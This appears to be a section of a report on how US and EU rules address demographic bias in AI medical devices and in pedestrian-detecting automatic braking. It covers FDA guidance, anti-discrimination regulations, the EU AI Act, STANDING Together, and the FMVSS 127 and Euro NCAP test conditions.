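The FDA's main advice on testing AI devices by group is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft. The FDA recommends that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, plan their analysis before seeing the results, and test on data from different sites than the training data. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the groups should generally be defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, and features of the disease and the clinical site. Following these recommendations would address several faults described earlier, including shortcuts that work only at the hospital that supplied the training data.

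The draft also suggests that the product's labelling include a model card, a short description of the model from which buyers can learn about its training data and performance. In October 2026, the FDA made finalising this guidance a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The final version will contain only nonbinding recommendations.

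Another FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. It covers changes a manufacturer plans in advance, such as retraining on new images. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A company could use such a plan to add images of dark skin to its training data, but it isn't required to.

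### US anti-discrimination rules

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, applies this prohibition to software that helps doctors make decisions. It also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. According to the American College of Radiology, hospitals had to comply by May 2025, but by then the government had removed several online resources meant to help them.

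The duty to identify tools fits image classifiers poorly. A chest X-ray network does not receive a record of the patient's race, so a hospital could argue that race is not an input, even though networks can recognise race from the image. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to use of the network.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The provision on decision tools is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register notice (2026), and the rest of the regulation remains in force, according to the notice.

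A change to the regulations under another law could weaken it in practice. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used to apply its Title VI regulations to disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than another, even unintentionally. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced a rule ending liability for disparate impact under those regulations. HHS issued the rule without seeking public comments, and it took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

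The July rule changed the Title VI regulations but did not change the regulation on decision tools. But a classifier's unequal errors are nearly always unintended, and disparate-impact rules exist to address that kind of harm. It is unclear how far the department will still pursue such errors under Section 1557 when the affected group is defined by race.

Hospitals can also set their own conditions when they buy software. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, offers them sample contract clauses and a checklist to use before buying an AI tool, and considers how well this approach works as federal requirements narrow.

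### The EU AI Act and STANDING Together

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets binding requirements for the data used to train high-risk systems. High-risk systems include medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale, as most diagnostic software does. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so, under strict conditions, which could help with the missing records that make audits difficult.

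The Act doesn't set a maximum gap in error rates between groups. A dataset could match the population and still contain too few people from a small group to train or test a network on them. It could also be representative but have worse labels for one group, although the Act's requirement on errors in the data should cover that.

These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. Until they apply, manufacturers need a CE mark under existing medical device rules. Walston and colleagues note that neither a CE mark nor FDA authorisation means that a product is safe and unbiased for particular groups.

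STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, gives more detailed advice. It published 29 voluntary recommendations in December 2024 after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen are for dataset creators, who should describe who is in the data, who is missing and why, how they recorded traits such as ethnicity, and how they assigned the labels. The other 11 are for dataset users, who should decide which groups might be at risk, compare the system's performance across those groups, and report what the data can't show.

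Such documentation would have revealed some of the faults described earlier, such as the separate sources of the positive and negative COVID-19 images, but it would not reveal a disease that doctors had overlooked.

### Tests of automatic braking

Article 10 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval laws. Car regulators and rating organisations test the vehicle rather than its training data. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, requires a car to avoid touching a pedestrian dummy. NHTSA issued the standard in 2024 and set a compliance deadline of September 2029 for most new cars and light trucks. A carmakers' association sued in January 2025 to overturn the standard.

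| Dummy | Light | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | Day and night | 10–60 km/h |
| Adult running from the left | Day | 10–60 km/h |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | Day | 10–50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the car's path | Day and night | 10–55 km/h |
| Adult walking ahead of the car | Day and night | 10–65 km/h |

The night tests take place in near-total darkness, with headlights on low or high beam. Collisions at only 40 km/h in the reflective-clothing tests suggest that the night tests are demanding. But the standard includes no test with a child in the dark, although the detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed far more children at night than by day.

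In Europe, Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for car buyers. Until it revised its tests for 2026, it used dummies of adult and child pedestrians, a cyclist and a motorcyclist. In most of the tests with a crossing pedestrian, the car travelled at 10 to 60 km/h. In other tests, the car turned at a junction or reversed towards a pedestrian. Some tests took place at night, with or without street lighting. Unlike the US standard, Euro NCAP gives a car partial credit for slowing down before it hits the dummy, so a car can get a good overall rating without avoiding the child dummy in every test.

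The adult dummy in both sets of tests is about the size of an average man, and the child dummy is about the size of a seven-year-old. A two-year-old about 87 centimetres tall would be completely hidden behind the 90-centimetre bonnet in the earlier example. Neither the US standard nor the European tests used until 2025 varied the dummy's skin tone or included a wheelchair user, someone with a walking frame or an adult pushing a pram, so a car could pass all these tests even if its software never recognised a wheelchair user.
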